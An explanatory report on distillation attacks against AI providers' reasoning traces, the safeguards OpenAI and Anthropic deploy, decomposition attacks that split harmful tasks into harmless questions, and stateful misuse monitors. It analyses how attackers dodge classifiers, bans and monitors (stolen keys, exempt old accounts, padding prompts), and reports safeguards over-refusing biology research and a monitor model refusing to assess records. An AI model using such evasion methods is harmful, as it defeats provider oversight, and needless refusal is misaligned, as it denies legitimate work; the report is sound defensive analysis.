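Success fell by a factor of 270 for earlier reasoning and about 25 for current reasoning. Earlier reasoning was easier to extract than current reasoning on the old model, but is harder to extract on the new one. This would be expected if binding accounted for much of the improvement, because binding restricts where an attacker can use old reasoning but doesn't protect reasoning the model is currently producing. But the comparison can't confirm this, because OpenAI changed the model, its training and the surrounding safeguards together. OpenAI says it is also applying some of the improvements to GPT-6 Astra.

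A distiller can make up for a low success rate by sending many requests. If each request succeeds independently at the average rate, collecting a million traces of current reasoning would have taken about 4.4 million requests against the old system and would take 111 million against the new one. Alibaba had more than 151 million exchanges with Claude in about three months, so a campaign of that size is possible, but the traces would be much more expensive and the campaign much easier to notice.

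But the average can mislead, as it can for jailbreaks. If nine techniques in a thousand worked every time and the rest never did, the average would still be 0.9%, but a laboratory that tested 12,000 techniques would find about 108 that work and could use only those. The cost of a campaign would then depend on how reliable the best technique is and how quickly OpenAI recognises it.

OpenAI also ran the tests itself, with automated attackers. Outside experts found universal jailbreaks in one of Anthropic's classifier systems after bounty participants had failed to, so the same could happen here. The improvement is probably too large to be a measurement error, but the 0.2% figure comes from tests against six attacker models and may not hold against a determined laboratory.

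In addition to these safeguards, OpenAI looks for coordinated campaigns across accounts and acts against the whole network when it confirms a violation. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that OpenAI takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

### Whether copying transfers restricted capabilities

Distillation could be a safety problem as well as a commercial one, because the student may learn a dangerous skill without the restrictions that the teacher's owner placed on it. Those restrictions are easy to lose. Classifiers stay on the provider's servers, and training a student only on helpful answers gives it few examples of refusal. It's harder to tell how much of the dangerous skill the student learns, because the distiller sees only the outputs that the safeguards let through.

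OpenAI studied this with cybersecurity, where an explanation of how to find and fix a weakness in a program also gives someone most of what they need to find and exploit one. A teacher model produced answers to coding and defensive cybersecurity tasks, all of them permissible. OpenAI then trained one version of a student model on the teacher's exact reasoning traces, and another version, from the same starting point, on the final answers, reasoning summaries and tool interactions that a customer would normally see.

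The students first learned to imitate the teacher's examples through supervised fine-tuning, then had a light round of reinforcement learning. OpenAI compared the students on cybersecurity benchmarks with different inference budgets, meaning the amount of computing they could use to work on their answers.

After the first stage, the student trained on exact traces generally did better than the one trained on summaries. After the second, according to OKDiario, it was ahead only at the largest budget tested, and the student trained on summaries did better at smaller budgets. Asianet Newsable says the advantage of exact traces persisted at "higher inference budgets". O'Shei reports that the student trained on exact traces did better after both stages, but doesn't mention budgets. OKDiario's account is probably the best guide because it is the most specific and is compatible with Asianet Newsable's.

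The length of exact traces may explain the reversal. A student that imitates them may learn to work at length and run out of budget before it reaches an answer. A student trained on summaries may learn to be brief, which helps when computing is scarce but hurts when a problem needs many steps. Reinforcement learning could also narrow the gap by letting the student trained on summaries discover some of the missing steps, as would follow from Beren's argument about distillation.

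OpenAI concludes that protecting reasoning may limit the transfer of skills useful for cyberattacks. The results support this for a user who uses a lot of computing, as someone attempting a difficult attack might well do. At smaller budgets the exact traces made the student worse, so the results don't show that hiding traces helps in general. It would be useful to know whether the advantage keeps growing beyond the largest budget or occurs only at that setting.

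Both students learned from the teacher, so the comparison measures only what the exact traces add to the visible answers. If the answers and summaries already transfer most of the skill, even perfect protection of the reasoning would not prevent most of that transfer.

Some evidence suggests that visible answers are enough to transfer a good deal of a model's capability. Anthropic reports that a student model can gain capabilities from exchanges unrelated to those capabilities. Academic work has likewise found that open models trained on the permitted answers of safeguarded models can recover some of what the safeguards withhold. If so, a classifier that blocks every dangerous request still can't prevent the transfer, because the harmless answers carry part of the skill. The provider would have to stop the distiller from collecting harmless answers in bulk, by identifying customers and limiting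 their use.

Tests of a finished model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, suggest that the transfer is far from complete. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested how well K3 could carry out cyberattacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 averaged 32.2% on a benchmark of 41 vulnerabilities in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, compared with 76.2% for the leading American models. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 tasks, and K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the American models.

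The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) says distillation can transfer capabilities with "minimal performance loss". If Moonshot did train K3 on American models' answers, the loss in this field was more than minimal. This may be because American safeguards block requests to write exploits, so a distiller gets few examples of the final and most dangerous steps. The institutes switched those safeguards off when they tested the American models, but a distiller can't. K3 could also have fallen short because Moonshot had less computing power. Nobody outside the company knows how much of K3's training data came from other models.

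K3's scores also provide no evidence about the reasoning that OpenAI's attackers sought in late July, because Moonshot had released the model on 16 July, eight days before the spike. A later model could have learned from any traces the attackers obtained.

Although K3 did not match its American rivals, it completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes judged that it could attack small, weakly defended companies on its own if someone gave it initial access. Its safeguards blocked none of this work. Moonshot lets anyone download the model, so it can't stop someone from using these capabilities by closing their account.

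## Anthropic's bans, usage caps and charges for blocked requests, October 2026

A distiller can collect a large training set from requests that fail 99% of the time if the penalty for failure is close to zero. On 12 October 2026 Anthropic described its defences against the distillation of Claude, several of which increase that penalty. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* divides them into three groups: restrictions on moving reasoning between accounts, a two-stage classifier to block attempts to extract reasoning, and penalties for persistent abusers, which include bans, usage caps and charges for blocked requests. Anthropic introduced these measures gradually. The charges began on 24 September, according to Clubic, a French technology site.

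The restrictions on reasoning, which resemble OpenAI's, also make bans more effective. An operator that loses an account may still hold encrypted reasoning it hasn't decoded. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, on several recent models only the account that created the reasoning, or a linked account (such as one in the same parent organisation), can use it. A banned operator can therefore no longer extract the stored reasoning through an unrelated account.

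### Limits on speed and spending

In the token bucket behind Anthropic's rate limits, the tokens are permissions to send a request, not fragments of text. The bucket holds at most $B$ tokens and gains $r$ new ones every second. Each request uses one, and the server rejects any request that arrives when the bucket is empty. Over $T$ seconds, a customer who starts with a full bucket can therefore send at most

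$$B + rT$$

requests. $B$ is the burst size and $r$ is the refill rate. If $B$ is 100 and $r$ is 1, the customer can send 100 requests at once and then one a second, or 3,700 in the first hour. A smaller bucket allows the same long-run rate but forces the customer to space requests evenly. Anthropic warns that it may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one request a second.

Anthropic limits requests, input text and output text separately, and a customer is held back by whichever limit they reach first. On the lowest of its three standard tiers, a customer of Claude Fable 5.1 can send 4,000 requests a minute but receive only 100,000 tokens of output in that time. If each answer takes 2,000 tokens, the output allowance runs out after 50 requests.

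The monthly spending cap is tighter still, at $500 on that tier. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) gives the price of Fable 5.1 as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Even if the input were free, $500 would buy only 10 million output tokens, or 5,000 answers of 2,000 tokens each, and an account running at full speed would reach the cap in 100 minutes. An operator that wanted 1.6 million exchanges a day, Alibaba's average over the summer, would need about 9,600 such accounts each month. Running that many would be a real burden, but Anthropic, in its June letter, attributed almost 25,000 accounts to Alibaba in the spring.

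Anthropic also limits how quickly a customer's use can grow. This "ramp limit" equals the customer's highest recent usage per minute plus a fixed step, so a dormant account can't jump to its maximum. It does less to slow someone who has stolen a busy customer's key, because the recent peak is already high. It doesn't apply to Anthropic's batch service, which accepts large jobs for later processing.

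All these limits apply to an organisation, so opening more accounts inside one organisation gains an attacker nothing. Registering separate organisations does, because each gets its own allowance. A provider could respond by giving a whole cluster of linked accounts one shared allowance. If an attacker has $n$ accounts, each limited to $L$ requests a day, and the provider fails to link $u$ of them, the attacker's daily total falls from $nL$ to

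$$(1+u)L.$$

With 3,500 accounts and a separate limit of 100 requests a day for each, a customer could make 350,000 requests a day. A shared limit would reduce this to 100 if the provider linked every account, but to only 17,600 if it missed 5% of them, because each missed account would keep its own limit. If the provider linked honest customers to the group by mistake, strangers would use up their allowance, though a cap would slow these customers down rather than shut them out as a ban would.

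### Why Anthropic checks in two stages

The classifier for reasoning extraction presumably works like Anthropic's two-stage safeguard against jailbreaks, in which a check that uses little computing screens all traffic and a better one examines suspicious requests. If the first check uses 1 unit of computing per request, the second uses 100, and 5% of requests go on to the second, the average is $1 + 0.05 \times 100 = 6$ units per request, compared with 100 if the better check ran on everything.

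The first stage has to catch nearly every attack, because requests it doesn't flag never reach the second. The second stage has to clear the flagged honest requests without clearing the attacks. If the first stage flags 99% of extraction attempts and 5% of honest requests, and the second confirms 95% of the flagged attempts and 1% of the flagged honest requests, the two stages together block about 94% of attempts and 0.05% of honest requests.

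These rates are invented, and the 1% would be hard to achieve because the requests from honest users that reach the second stage are those that look most like attacks. An attacker also has good reason to concentrate on the first stage, because getting past it is enough to avoid the better check.

### The price of a success

A simple model shows how classifiers, bans and charges work together. Let $c$ be the price of one attempt, $k$ the price of an account, $m$ the number of attempts that an account makes before the provider bans it, and $p$ the chance that an attempt succeeds. Each attempt uses up one $m$th of an account, so it costs $c + k/m$ in total. A success takes $1/p$ attempts on average, so the expected cost per success is

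$$\frac{c + k/m}{p}.$$

The values in this table are invented. One attacker buys accounts for $2 each and pays 2 cents per attempt. The other buys stolen keys for 50 cents each and pays nothing per attempt, because the key's owner is billed.

| Defence | Attacker with bought accounts | Attacker with stolen keys |
|---|---|---|
| Ban after 50 attempts, 1% of attempts succeed | $6 | $1 |
| Ban after 5 attempts, 1% succeed | $42 | $10 |
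| Ban after 5 attempts, 0.1% succeed | $420 | $100 |

Faster bans and a better classifier multiply each other's effect. For the first attacker, a million reasoning traces would cost $6 million under the weakest defence and $420 million under the strongest. At $420 per trace, paying experts to write out their own reasoning might well be cheaper, and Beren says American companies already do this.

Charging for blocked requests matters less in this example. If the provider charged only for successful attempts, the first attacker's cost per success would fall from $6 to $4.02 when bans come after 50 attempts, and from $42 to $40.02 when they come after five. The charge therefore raises the attacker's costs by about half when bans are slow but only 5% when they are fast, so it is most useful against an attacker whose accounts last a long time.

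The charges are also small. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* states that a customer pays the model's ordinary input rate for a request that a classifier blocks before any output appears, if the reason for the block is biology, the development of competing AI models, or reasoning extraction. On Fable 5.1, a blocked request of 2,000 tokens costs 2 cents. The laboratory that tested over 12,000 extraction techniques on Claude would have paid about $240 if every attempt had been a blocked request of that length. If each attempt had included a conversation of 100,000 tokens, the total would have been about $12,000, which a company that trains large models could easily afford.

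The charge could still discourage people with little money. Blocked requests also count against the customer's rate limits, so a failed search uses up an account's allowance even when Anthropic doesn't charge for it.

The model treats $p$ as fixed, but a search is worth paying for because it can raise $p$. Finding a technique that works half the time would cut an attacker's cost under the weakest defence from $6 to 12 cents per trace. From then on, the provider's best defence is to recognise the technique quickly. Clubic reports that Anthropic has banned some accounts less than two hours after a campaign began. A campaign running at the rate of Alibaba's busiest day would collect 250,000 exchanges in two hours, but most campaigns probably start more slowly.

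Stolen keys and payment cards weaken almost every part of this scheme. When an attacker uses a stolen key, Anthropic's charge for a blocked request falls on the key's owner, though a strange bill might alert the owner to the theft. With a stolen card, the cardholder's bank may reverse the charge, leaving Anthropic with the cost. A stolen key can also come with much higher limits, since the spending cap on the highest standard tier is $200,000 a month, 400 times the cap on the lowest. Bans still hurt this attacker, as the table shows. Stolen keys are also in limited supply, so if Anthropic disables them faster, thieves can probably charge more for those that remain.

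Old accounts were also exempt from one of Anthropic's checks on some models in October. Anthropic had begun to reject requests in which someone had altered the conversation before a block of reasoning, but on the models available in September it applied this check only to API accounts created on or after 31 August. It started with new accounts because it saw the highest concentration of distillation-related abuse there. This was a sensible way to spare established customers, but it let anyone who had stolen or bought an older account avoid the check. Anthropic applies the check to every API account on its later models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but older accounts remain exempt on Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and the smaller models released with them.

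### The claimed results

Anthropic says the number of reasoning tokens distillers extract is now "10 to 100 times lower than it was before". The Straits Times reports that Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation and described the system as "roughly as robust" as its safeguards against helping to build biological weapons. Anthropic says the classifier's false positive rate is below 0.1%.

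A campaign that would once have obtained a million traces would still obtain 100,000 after a 90% drop, but only 10,000 after a 99% drop. 100,000 traces could still be useful for training, especially if the operator chose difficult problems.

All these figures come from Anthropic's own evaluations, and nobody outside the company has confirmed them. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it recognises. Suppose distillers used to extract 100 million tokens a day, all of which Anthropic detected, and now extract 5 million by methods it knows and 20 million by a method it hasn't noticed. Anthropic would measure a drop of 95%, but the real drop would be 75%. Anthropic may already have undercounted once, in its June letter about Alibaba.

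The measured drop also covers only reasoning, although some headlines described it as a drop in the data distillers harvest. A distiller can still save Claude's ordinary answers and the summaries of its reasoning. OpenAI's experiment with two student models suggests that answers and summaries are sometimes better training material than the reasoning itself, at least for a student with little computing power to spend on each problem. A distiller could therefore keep much more than 1% of the benefit after a 99% fall in extracted reasoning.

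The comparison with biological weapons is harder to interpret. Testers found ways past those safeguards after many hours, and a single detailed answer about a weapon could do lasting harm. A distiller needs an enormous number of answers, so if Anthropic closes a gap within a day, the distiller gets only a day's worth of traces. Equally robust classifiers should therefore protect reasoning better than they protect weapons information, as long as Anthropic notices when one fails.

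Attackers will adapt, and according to Clubic, Anthropic acknowledges that it doesn't know how long its defences will hold against new techniques. Anthropic also says Zhipu extracted cyber capabilities from leading American models to build GLM-5.3, which a US government centre judged to be the most capable openly available model for cyberattacks. Zhipu did not immediately respond to Reuters. If Anthropic is right, distillers had already obtained valuable capabilities before these defences were complete, and later safeguards cannot undo that.

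### What legitimate customers pay

Charging for a refusal is an exception to the usual practice. Anthropic's *How do I pay for my Claude API usage?* says that customers pay only for successful calls, not failed requests. The charge is technically consistent with this policy because Anthropic's servers report a refusal as a successful response with no content, though customers charged for an empty response may not find that persuasive.

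Charges for wrongly blocked requests are trivial for most customers. A customer who sends Fable 5.1 a million requests a month, each with 2,000 tokens of input, pays at least $20,000. If the classifier wrongly blocked 0.1% of them, the charges for those 1,000 requests would be $20.

But the errors are unlikely to be spread evenly. Anthropic lists ordinary instructions that can trigger the extraction classifier, such as telling Claude to fill in a "scratchpad" before it answers or to put its reasoning in a named field of its output. A developer may have written such an instruction years ago to get better answers from an older model. If it is in a product's standing instructions, the classifier could block every request the product sends. At 100,000 requests a day, the developer would owe $2,000 a day for blocked requests, and the product would not work until somebody rewrote the instruction.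 Anthropic recommends no substitute model for these refusals, but tells developers to change the prompt and contact support if Claude still declines.

Biologists have a different complaint. Anthropic says it charges for refusals only in categories where it measures few false positives, so it doesn't charge for blocked cybersecurity requests. Yet Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* calls its safeguards "intentionally broad" and advises against using Fable 5 or 5.1 for professional biology research, because the safeguards block a large fraction of questions about virology, toxicology and drug design. Anthropic might not count a refusal as a false positive if it meant the classifier to block the question, even when an honest researcher asked it. It could then measure few false positives while charging many honest researchers for refusals.

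Researchers who turn on automatic switching can get an answer from a less capable Opus model, but they pay for both the blocked request and the replacement. Anthropic gives a credit for the cost of processing the conversation again. For about an hour, the API also sends later messages in the same conversation straight to the model that answered, which avoids another charge. The same charges apply in Claude's apps, where the classifiers check files, search results and connected services as well as the user's message, so a user may pay for a refusal caused by somebody else's document.

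The restrictions on reasoning have created extra work for developers as well as costing them money. For accounts under the new check, a request can produce an error if the developer's software has summarised old messages, inserted a reminder or changed the available tools partway through a task. Developers can instead have Anthropic's servers discard the affected reasoning, but, as at OpenAI, the model may then have to repeat it at the customer's expense. Repeating 20,000 tokens of reasoning on Fable 5.1 would cost a dollar.

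Clubic reports that several developers had to change their software. Anthropic has tried to reduce the disruption by offering its own tool for summarising old messages and a way to add or remove tools without editing earlier turns. Anthropic's developer documentation for *Preserved thinking* also lists changes that cause no trouble, such as adding messages at the end or changing the maximum answer length. Developers who comply get some benefit, because an unaltered conversation is easier to cache (store for reuse), which makes later requests faster and cheaper.

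Anthropic gives up revenue too. It says it has turned away trillions of tokens from malicious networks. At Fable 5.1's list prices, each trillion would be worth $10 million if it were all input and $50 million if it were all output. The real loss is probably smaller, since some of the traffic would have gone to cheaper models and some of the payments would have come from stolen cards.

A mistaken ban harms a customer far more than a mistaken charge. Mint's *Fintech CTO slams Anthropic over mass Claude suspensions* reports that on 18 April 2026, months before the October announcement, Anthropic suspended all the accounts of Belo, a Latin American payments company, at once. There were more than 60. The notice cited "a high volume of signals" of policy violations but did not identify any of them, and Belo could appeal only through an online form. Employees lost access to their past conversations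 and to the software they had connected to Claude.

Pato Molina, Belo's chief technology officer, complained publicly on X. Anthropic restored the accounts more than 15 hours after his first post and apologised, and Molina said the suspension appeared to have been a false positive. Bans work against account networks because they cover a whole organisation, but this also meant that one error stopped more than 60 people from working. Belo got its accounts back after its complaint had spread widely online, and a smaller customer could not count on getting that much attention.

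## Harmful tasks split into harmless questions, and monitors that read across conversations

Anthropic's bans and charges depend on a classifier recognising prohibited requests. A decomposition attack splits a harmful task into permissible questions, so the provider has nothing to block or charge for.

People can uncover ordinary secrets in the same way. Suppose a manufacturer has decided to close a factory but wants to keep this secret until spring, so it tells staff not to discuss closures. An outsider asks the property department whether it will renew the factory's lease, the recruitment department whether the factory will take apprentices next year, and the sales department which plant will fill orders after March. Staff answer because landlords, school-leavers and customers ask these questions all the time.

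Each answer is weak evidence of a closure, but together they can be strong evidence. Suppose the outsider starts with a 10% suspicion, or odds of 1 to 9, and each answer is three times as likely if the company plans a closure as if it doesn't. If the answers are otherwise independent, each one triples the odds. Three answers bring them to 27 to 9, or 75%, and a fourth to 81 to 9, or 90%. The company could prevent this by refusing to tell customers who will fill their orders, but that would probably harm it more than the leak would.

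An AI provider has one advantage over this company. The same model answers every question, so a monitor could compare the questions if it knew they came from one person.

### The papers of 2024

Brown and colleagues trace decomposition attacks on language models to two papers from 2024. In *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov and colleagues defined a quantity called "impermissible information leakage" and studied how much it grows when an attacker asks a series of harmless-looking questions. Their test questions came from WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions that border on dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

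*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, studied pairing a weak model with a strong one, an approach Brown and colleagues later adopted. The paper tested this on tasks involving Python scripts, which Claude 3 Opus had generated and GPT-4 judged. The result implies that a company can't show that its model is safe by testing that model alone, because an attacker can pair it with another.

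Neither paper showed that an attacker could get something the safeguards would have withheld. Brown and colleagues point out that strong models answer both WMDP questions and the example tasks from Jones and colleagues when asked directly. An attacker would have no reason to split them up.

### Measuring what the attacker gains

Brown and colleagues measured "misuse uplift", which is how much more harm an attacker can do with a particular model than with their own knowledge and tools alone. Most safety tests count refusals instead.

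The two measures can differ widely. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that anyone can download, solves more than 90% of the tasks in HarmBench, a common test of jailbreaks, with almost no special prompting. A provider whose model refuses every HarmBench task therefore denies an attacker very little. WMDP has the opposite fault, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered over 99.9% of its questions.

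Their other measure was detectability, or how easily a provider could tell the attack from ordinary use. An attack that gets every answer is less of a threat if the provider closes the account within minutes.

To measure uplift, they needed questions that a strong model can answer but refuses to, and that a weak model can't answer at all. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions to be more dangerous and more difficult, then applied three filters:

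- Several strong models without safety training had to agree on the answer, as a check that the question had one.
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to refuse the question.
- Two weaker models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral-8x22B, had to get it wrong in at least four of five runs.

Fifty biology questions passed the filters. The paper's main text gives 4,800 candidates, while the batches in its appendix add up to 7,500, so about 1% or less passed. The questions show what decomposition can do when a task meets all the conditions, but the low yield is a reason for caution because such tasks may be uncommon.

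The attacker's weak model, again Qwen2.5-7B, chose among four options after reading the strong model's answers to its sub-questions. Random guessing would get 25% right. When Qwen answered its sub-questions itself, it got between 28% and 33% right, depending on the number of sub-questions, so almost all accuracy above that came from the strong model.

### Decomposition compared with jailbreaks

Brown and colleagues compared decomposition with three single-turn jailbreaks, which try to get the answer in one exchange, and with Crescendo, which approaches the forbidden subject gradually over several turns. Each attack could call the strong model twelve times per question. The table shows the percentage of the 50 questions that each attack got right. Of the single-turn jailbreaks, it includes only Adversarial Reasoning, which had the best average. The last row gives the unweighted mean across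 the six models.

| Strong model | Single-turn jailbreak | Crescendo | Decomposition, earlier version | Decomposition, improved version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.7 | 20.7 | 41.6 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 65.3 | 52.7 | 52.8 | 65.6 |
| GPT-4o | 70.7 | 65.3 | 68.4 | 74.0 |
| o3-mini | 84.0 | 86.1 | 82.0 | 81.2 |
| o3 | 56.7 | 53.3 | 52.0 | 68.8 |
| o1-preview | 76.0 | 54.0 | 60.4 | 64.0 |
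| Average | 66.6 | 55.4 | 59.5 | 66.6 |

On average, the improved decomposition attack and the best single-turn jailbreak did equally well. Decomposition led by 12 points on o3 but was slightly behind on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although the paper calls it the strongest attack on both. These were the two models that refused most. A score of 70% on 50 questions has a standard error of about 6.5 points, so most of the differences between the two attacks are too small to interpret. The main reason to worry about decomposition is therefore that it is hard to detect.

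The improved version differs from the earlier one only in the model that splits the question. Brown and colleagues trained Qwen on 700 examples of how o3-mini breaks down ordinary exam questions, and the attack then worked better on every target except o3-mini. With o3 as the target, the score rose from 52% to 69%. Qwen had learned to ask more useful questions. It knew no more biology than before, since its score without a strong model barely changed. Nothing in the training examples was harmful, so there would have been no grounds for a safety classifier to withhold them.

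Using more sub-questions also helped, at least when GPT-4.1 answered them. But decomposition got fewer WMDP questions right than asking the strong model directly, presumably because some of the meaning is lost when a weak model splits the problem and reassembles the answers. Attackers therefore use it only when the strong model refuses to answer directly.

Uplift also depends on the attacker's own model, and downloadable models keep improving. In a later experiment on the same questions, Qwen2.5-72B scored 68% alone and 78% with help from GPT-5. Qwen3-235B scored 73% with or without GPT-5, although help from Gemini 2.5 raised its score to 85%. A strong model's safeguards matter less once an attacker can get the same answers from a model on their own computer. These questions were hard only for the weaker models that Brown and colleagues had used to filter them. On a smaller set of cybersecurity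 questions, uplift was modest from the start, partly because the strong models refused fewer of them.

### One prompt at a time

The detection tests used the same two groups of questions. Brown and colleagues labelled a prompt harmful if an attack had produced it from one of the refused questions, and harmless if it came from WMDP. They measured each detector by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. The AUC is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for random guessing.

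Meta's classifier Llama Guard 3 had an AUC of 0.71 on jailbreak prompts and 0.60 on decomposed questions. After training on a fifth of the prompts from the same attacks, it reached 0.89 and 0.76. A provider would rarely have such good examples of an attack in advance.

A sub-question is labelled harmful because it came from a harmful task, even if a biology student might ask exactly the same thing. A detector could therefore score badly because it works poorly or because the prompt really is harmless. The comparison prompts are also harder to tell apart from the harmful ones than ordinary traffic would be, since most ordinary traffic has nothing to do with dangerous biology.

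Detection is even harder when attackers pad harmful prompts with ordinary requests. When one prompt in ten was harmful and the researchers set the threshold to catch 90% of the harmful prompts, 15.6% of the flagged prompts were harmful. The base-rate formula given earlier implies that the classifier flagged about 54% of the harmless prompts. When one prompt in a thousand was harmful, only 0.3% of the flagged prompts were harmful.

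### A buffer of the thirty most suspicious prompts

The stateful monitor that Brown and colleagues built tries to judge users instead of prompts. It does so in four steps.

1. A classifier scores each new prompt for harmfulness on its own.
2. The system keeps the user's 30 highest-scoring prompts in a buffer, whichever conversations they came from, in order from most to least suspicious.
3. When the user sends another prompt, a language model reads the buffer, looks for a pattern of misuse and returns a verdict of harmful or harmless.
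4. If the verdict is harmful, the system flags the user and refuses further requests.

The language model has to detect that several of the 30 prompts belong together, because the monitor doesn't sort them into topics or possible projects.

Keeping the most suspicious prompts is a defence against padding. Suppose one prompt in a hundred is part of an attack. A monitor that read only the latest 30 prompts would receive two or more parts of the attack less than 4% of the time. A history of 400 prompts contains four parts on average, and the buffer keeps all four if each one's suspicion score is in the top 30, or 7.5%. Ranking prompts this roughly is much easier for the first classifier than deciding whether any one prompt is harmful. The defence fails if the attacker can write sub-questions that look more innocent than the padding.

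The buffer also saves computation. It changes only when a new prompt scores higher than one already in it, so the system can reuse most of its earlier work.

In the main test, the researchers simulated users with 10 to 400 earlier prompts. With a fine-tuned Llama Guard as the monitor, the buffer raised the AUC on decomposition attacks only from 0.76 to 0.79. With Llama 3 70B, a larger and more capable model, the AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86. Reading across conversations clearly helps, but mainly when the monitor is capable enough to connect them.

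Even an AUC of 0.86 is far from what a provider needs. If the scores of attackers and honest users follow bell curves of equal width, a monitor with this AUC that catches 90% of attackers will also flag about 40% of honest users. If it may flag only 0.1% of honest users, it will catch about 6% of attackers. In a service with 100 attackers among a million accounts, it would then flag about six attackers and 1,000 honest users. The real curves may have different shapes, but the monitor could at best help the provider decide which accounts to examine more closely.

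The paper's table of errors is less encouraging than it looks. At a threshold meant to catch 90% of harmful cases, between 13% and 19% of the buffer's flags were correct, however much the attacker diluted the harmful prompts. (The table calls the remainder the false positive rate, but it is actually the share of flags that were wrong.) It is suspicious that this share stayed so steady. At the greatest dilution, one harmful prompt in 4,000, a user with 400 prompts would usually have none for the monitor to find, yet 17% of flags were still correct. The figure may mostly reflect how many of the simulated users were attackers. Brown and colleagues conclude that padding can still defeat every detector they tried.

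The test also measures only whether the monitor can recognise an attacker from a sample of their history, not whether it would do so before the attacker got the last answer.

### When to interrupt

Several monitors that read an interaction from beginning to end are designed mainly around when to intervene. Their designers want to stop a harmful task before it succeeds without interrupting people who are only asking related questions.

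In 2025, Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues published DecomposedHarm, a dataset of harmful tasks for AI agents split into ordinary-looking steps, with harmless tasks for comparison. They also designed a monitor that reads the user's messages as they accumulate. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested a wide range of monitors on 582 of the harmful tasks and 583 harmless ones. A language model played the agent and its tools, so each task became a full record of messages and actions.

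In each harmful record, they marked a "harm window", which starts when the agent first commits to something harmful and ends when it carries out the act that achieves the user's goal. The typical window was ten messages long. A monitor got credit for timing only if its first flag fell inside the window.

With a limit of one false alarm per ten harmless tasks, a monitor that saw only the agent's current message flagged 78% of harmful tasks, and one that also read the earlier messages flagged 94%. History helped, but much less of it was necessary than in the tests by Brown and colleagues. This is probably because an agent has to carry out the harmful task itself, and some of its actions look bad on their own. In a question-and-answer attack, the incriminating step happens on the attacker's computer.

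The monitors did much worse on timing. The one that flagged 94% of harmful tasks did so inside the window in only 43% of them, and the best monitor on timing reached 50%. Nearly all the other flags came too early. Pramod and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same data they used for scoring, and a fairer procedure lowered the timing scores by about 0.12 on average.

Early flags are often smaller failures than these scores suggest. Many came just before the window opened, on preparatory steps or on the user's request for the first harmful act, and stopping the task there would have prevented the harm. The 10% allowance for false alarms is a more serious problem, because a provider with a million accounts would wrongly flag about 100,000 of them.

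For most of the models tested, monitors that judged the agent's actions also flagged 28% to 48% of the records in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. A provider might want to know about these users, but there is nothing left to stop, and each flag takes up a reviewer's time.

### Reading the answer before the user does

In *One Turn Too Late*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue that a monitor can't time its intervention well if it reads only the user's questions. In the factory example, the user asks which plant will fill orders after March. The reply "your account manager will let you know" reveals nothing, but a reply that names a plant in another country reveals a great deal. A monitor that sees only questions has to treat both cases alike, so it will be either too strict or too lenient.

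Their monitor, TurnGate, reads the whole conversation and the reply that the model has written but not yet delivered. It then either passes the reply or replaces it with a refusal. The aim is to block at the turn

$$t^*=\min\{t:\mathrm{Suff}(x_t,g)=1\},$$

where $x_t$ is the conversation up to turn $t$, including the waiting reply, and $g$ is the harmful goal. $\mathrm{Suff}$ equals 1 if that information would be enough for a capable person to achieve the goal. In a harmless conversation this never happens, and TurnGate should never block.

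To create training data, an automated attacker pursued 200 harmful goals in chemistry and 200 in cybersecurity, adapting its questions to the answers it got. Each conversation ended when a separate check found that the attacker had enough information, and that turn became the correct point to block. Twenty conversations per goal produced 8,000 harmful examples. The researchers matched them with 8,000 harmless ones that used similar technical vocabulary, so that the monitor couldn't succeed by reacting to alarming words. They trained a small model on these examples and then used reinforcement learning to penalise blocks that came too early or too late.

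Shen and colleagues report that TurnGate detects harmful intent substantially better than earlier monitors while causing few needless refusals. They also report that it works on subjects, attackers and target models that it wasn't trained on.

However, waiting until the last moment to block leaves the attacker with most of the answers. If a task needs ten, a perfectly timed block comes after the attacker has received nine, and the attacker can then look for the tenth in a new conversation, from another provider or in a textbook. If the attacker already had one of the ten from elsewhere, the conversation may never contain enough for TurnGate to block anything. To guard against this, a provider would have to intervene earlier and refuse more innocent questions.

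### Long records

A monitor can get worse at telling malicious activity from innocent activity when it reads more history. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested monitors on records of AI agents making bank transfers. As the records grew past 50,000 tokens, a standard monitor gave innocent and malicious ones nearly the same suspicion score, because it had begun to rate innocent activity as suspicious. The researchers then had one model extract a short ledger of relevant facts and another judge only the ledger. For most types of violation, this increased the gap between malicious and innocent scores from about zero to more than 1.5 points on a five-point scale.

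In one type, the agent split a forbidden payment into several small ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to assess 80% to 100% of the records of this type, apparently because it misclassified the job as a request to help with money laundering. Asking for a neutral ledger avoided the refusals, but the neutral wording sometimes caused the judging model to miss the pattern.

The ledger and the buffer of 30 prompts solve a similar problem, since both reduce a long history to something a model can read carefully. The monitors compare as follows:

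| Monitor | What it reads | When it decides | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer (Brown and colleagues) | The user's 30 most suspicious prompts from all conversations | At each new prompt | AUC of 0.86 with the better reader |
| Two versions of DecomposedHarm's monitor, as tested by Pramod and colleagues | All messages from the user and tools so far | At each incoming message | Flagged 94–95% of harmful tasks, 14–26% in the harm window |
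| Action monitor (Pramod and colleagues) | The whole interaction, to judge the agent's latest action | At each message from the agent | Flagged 94%, 43% in the window |
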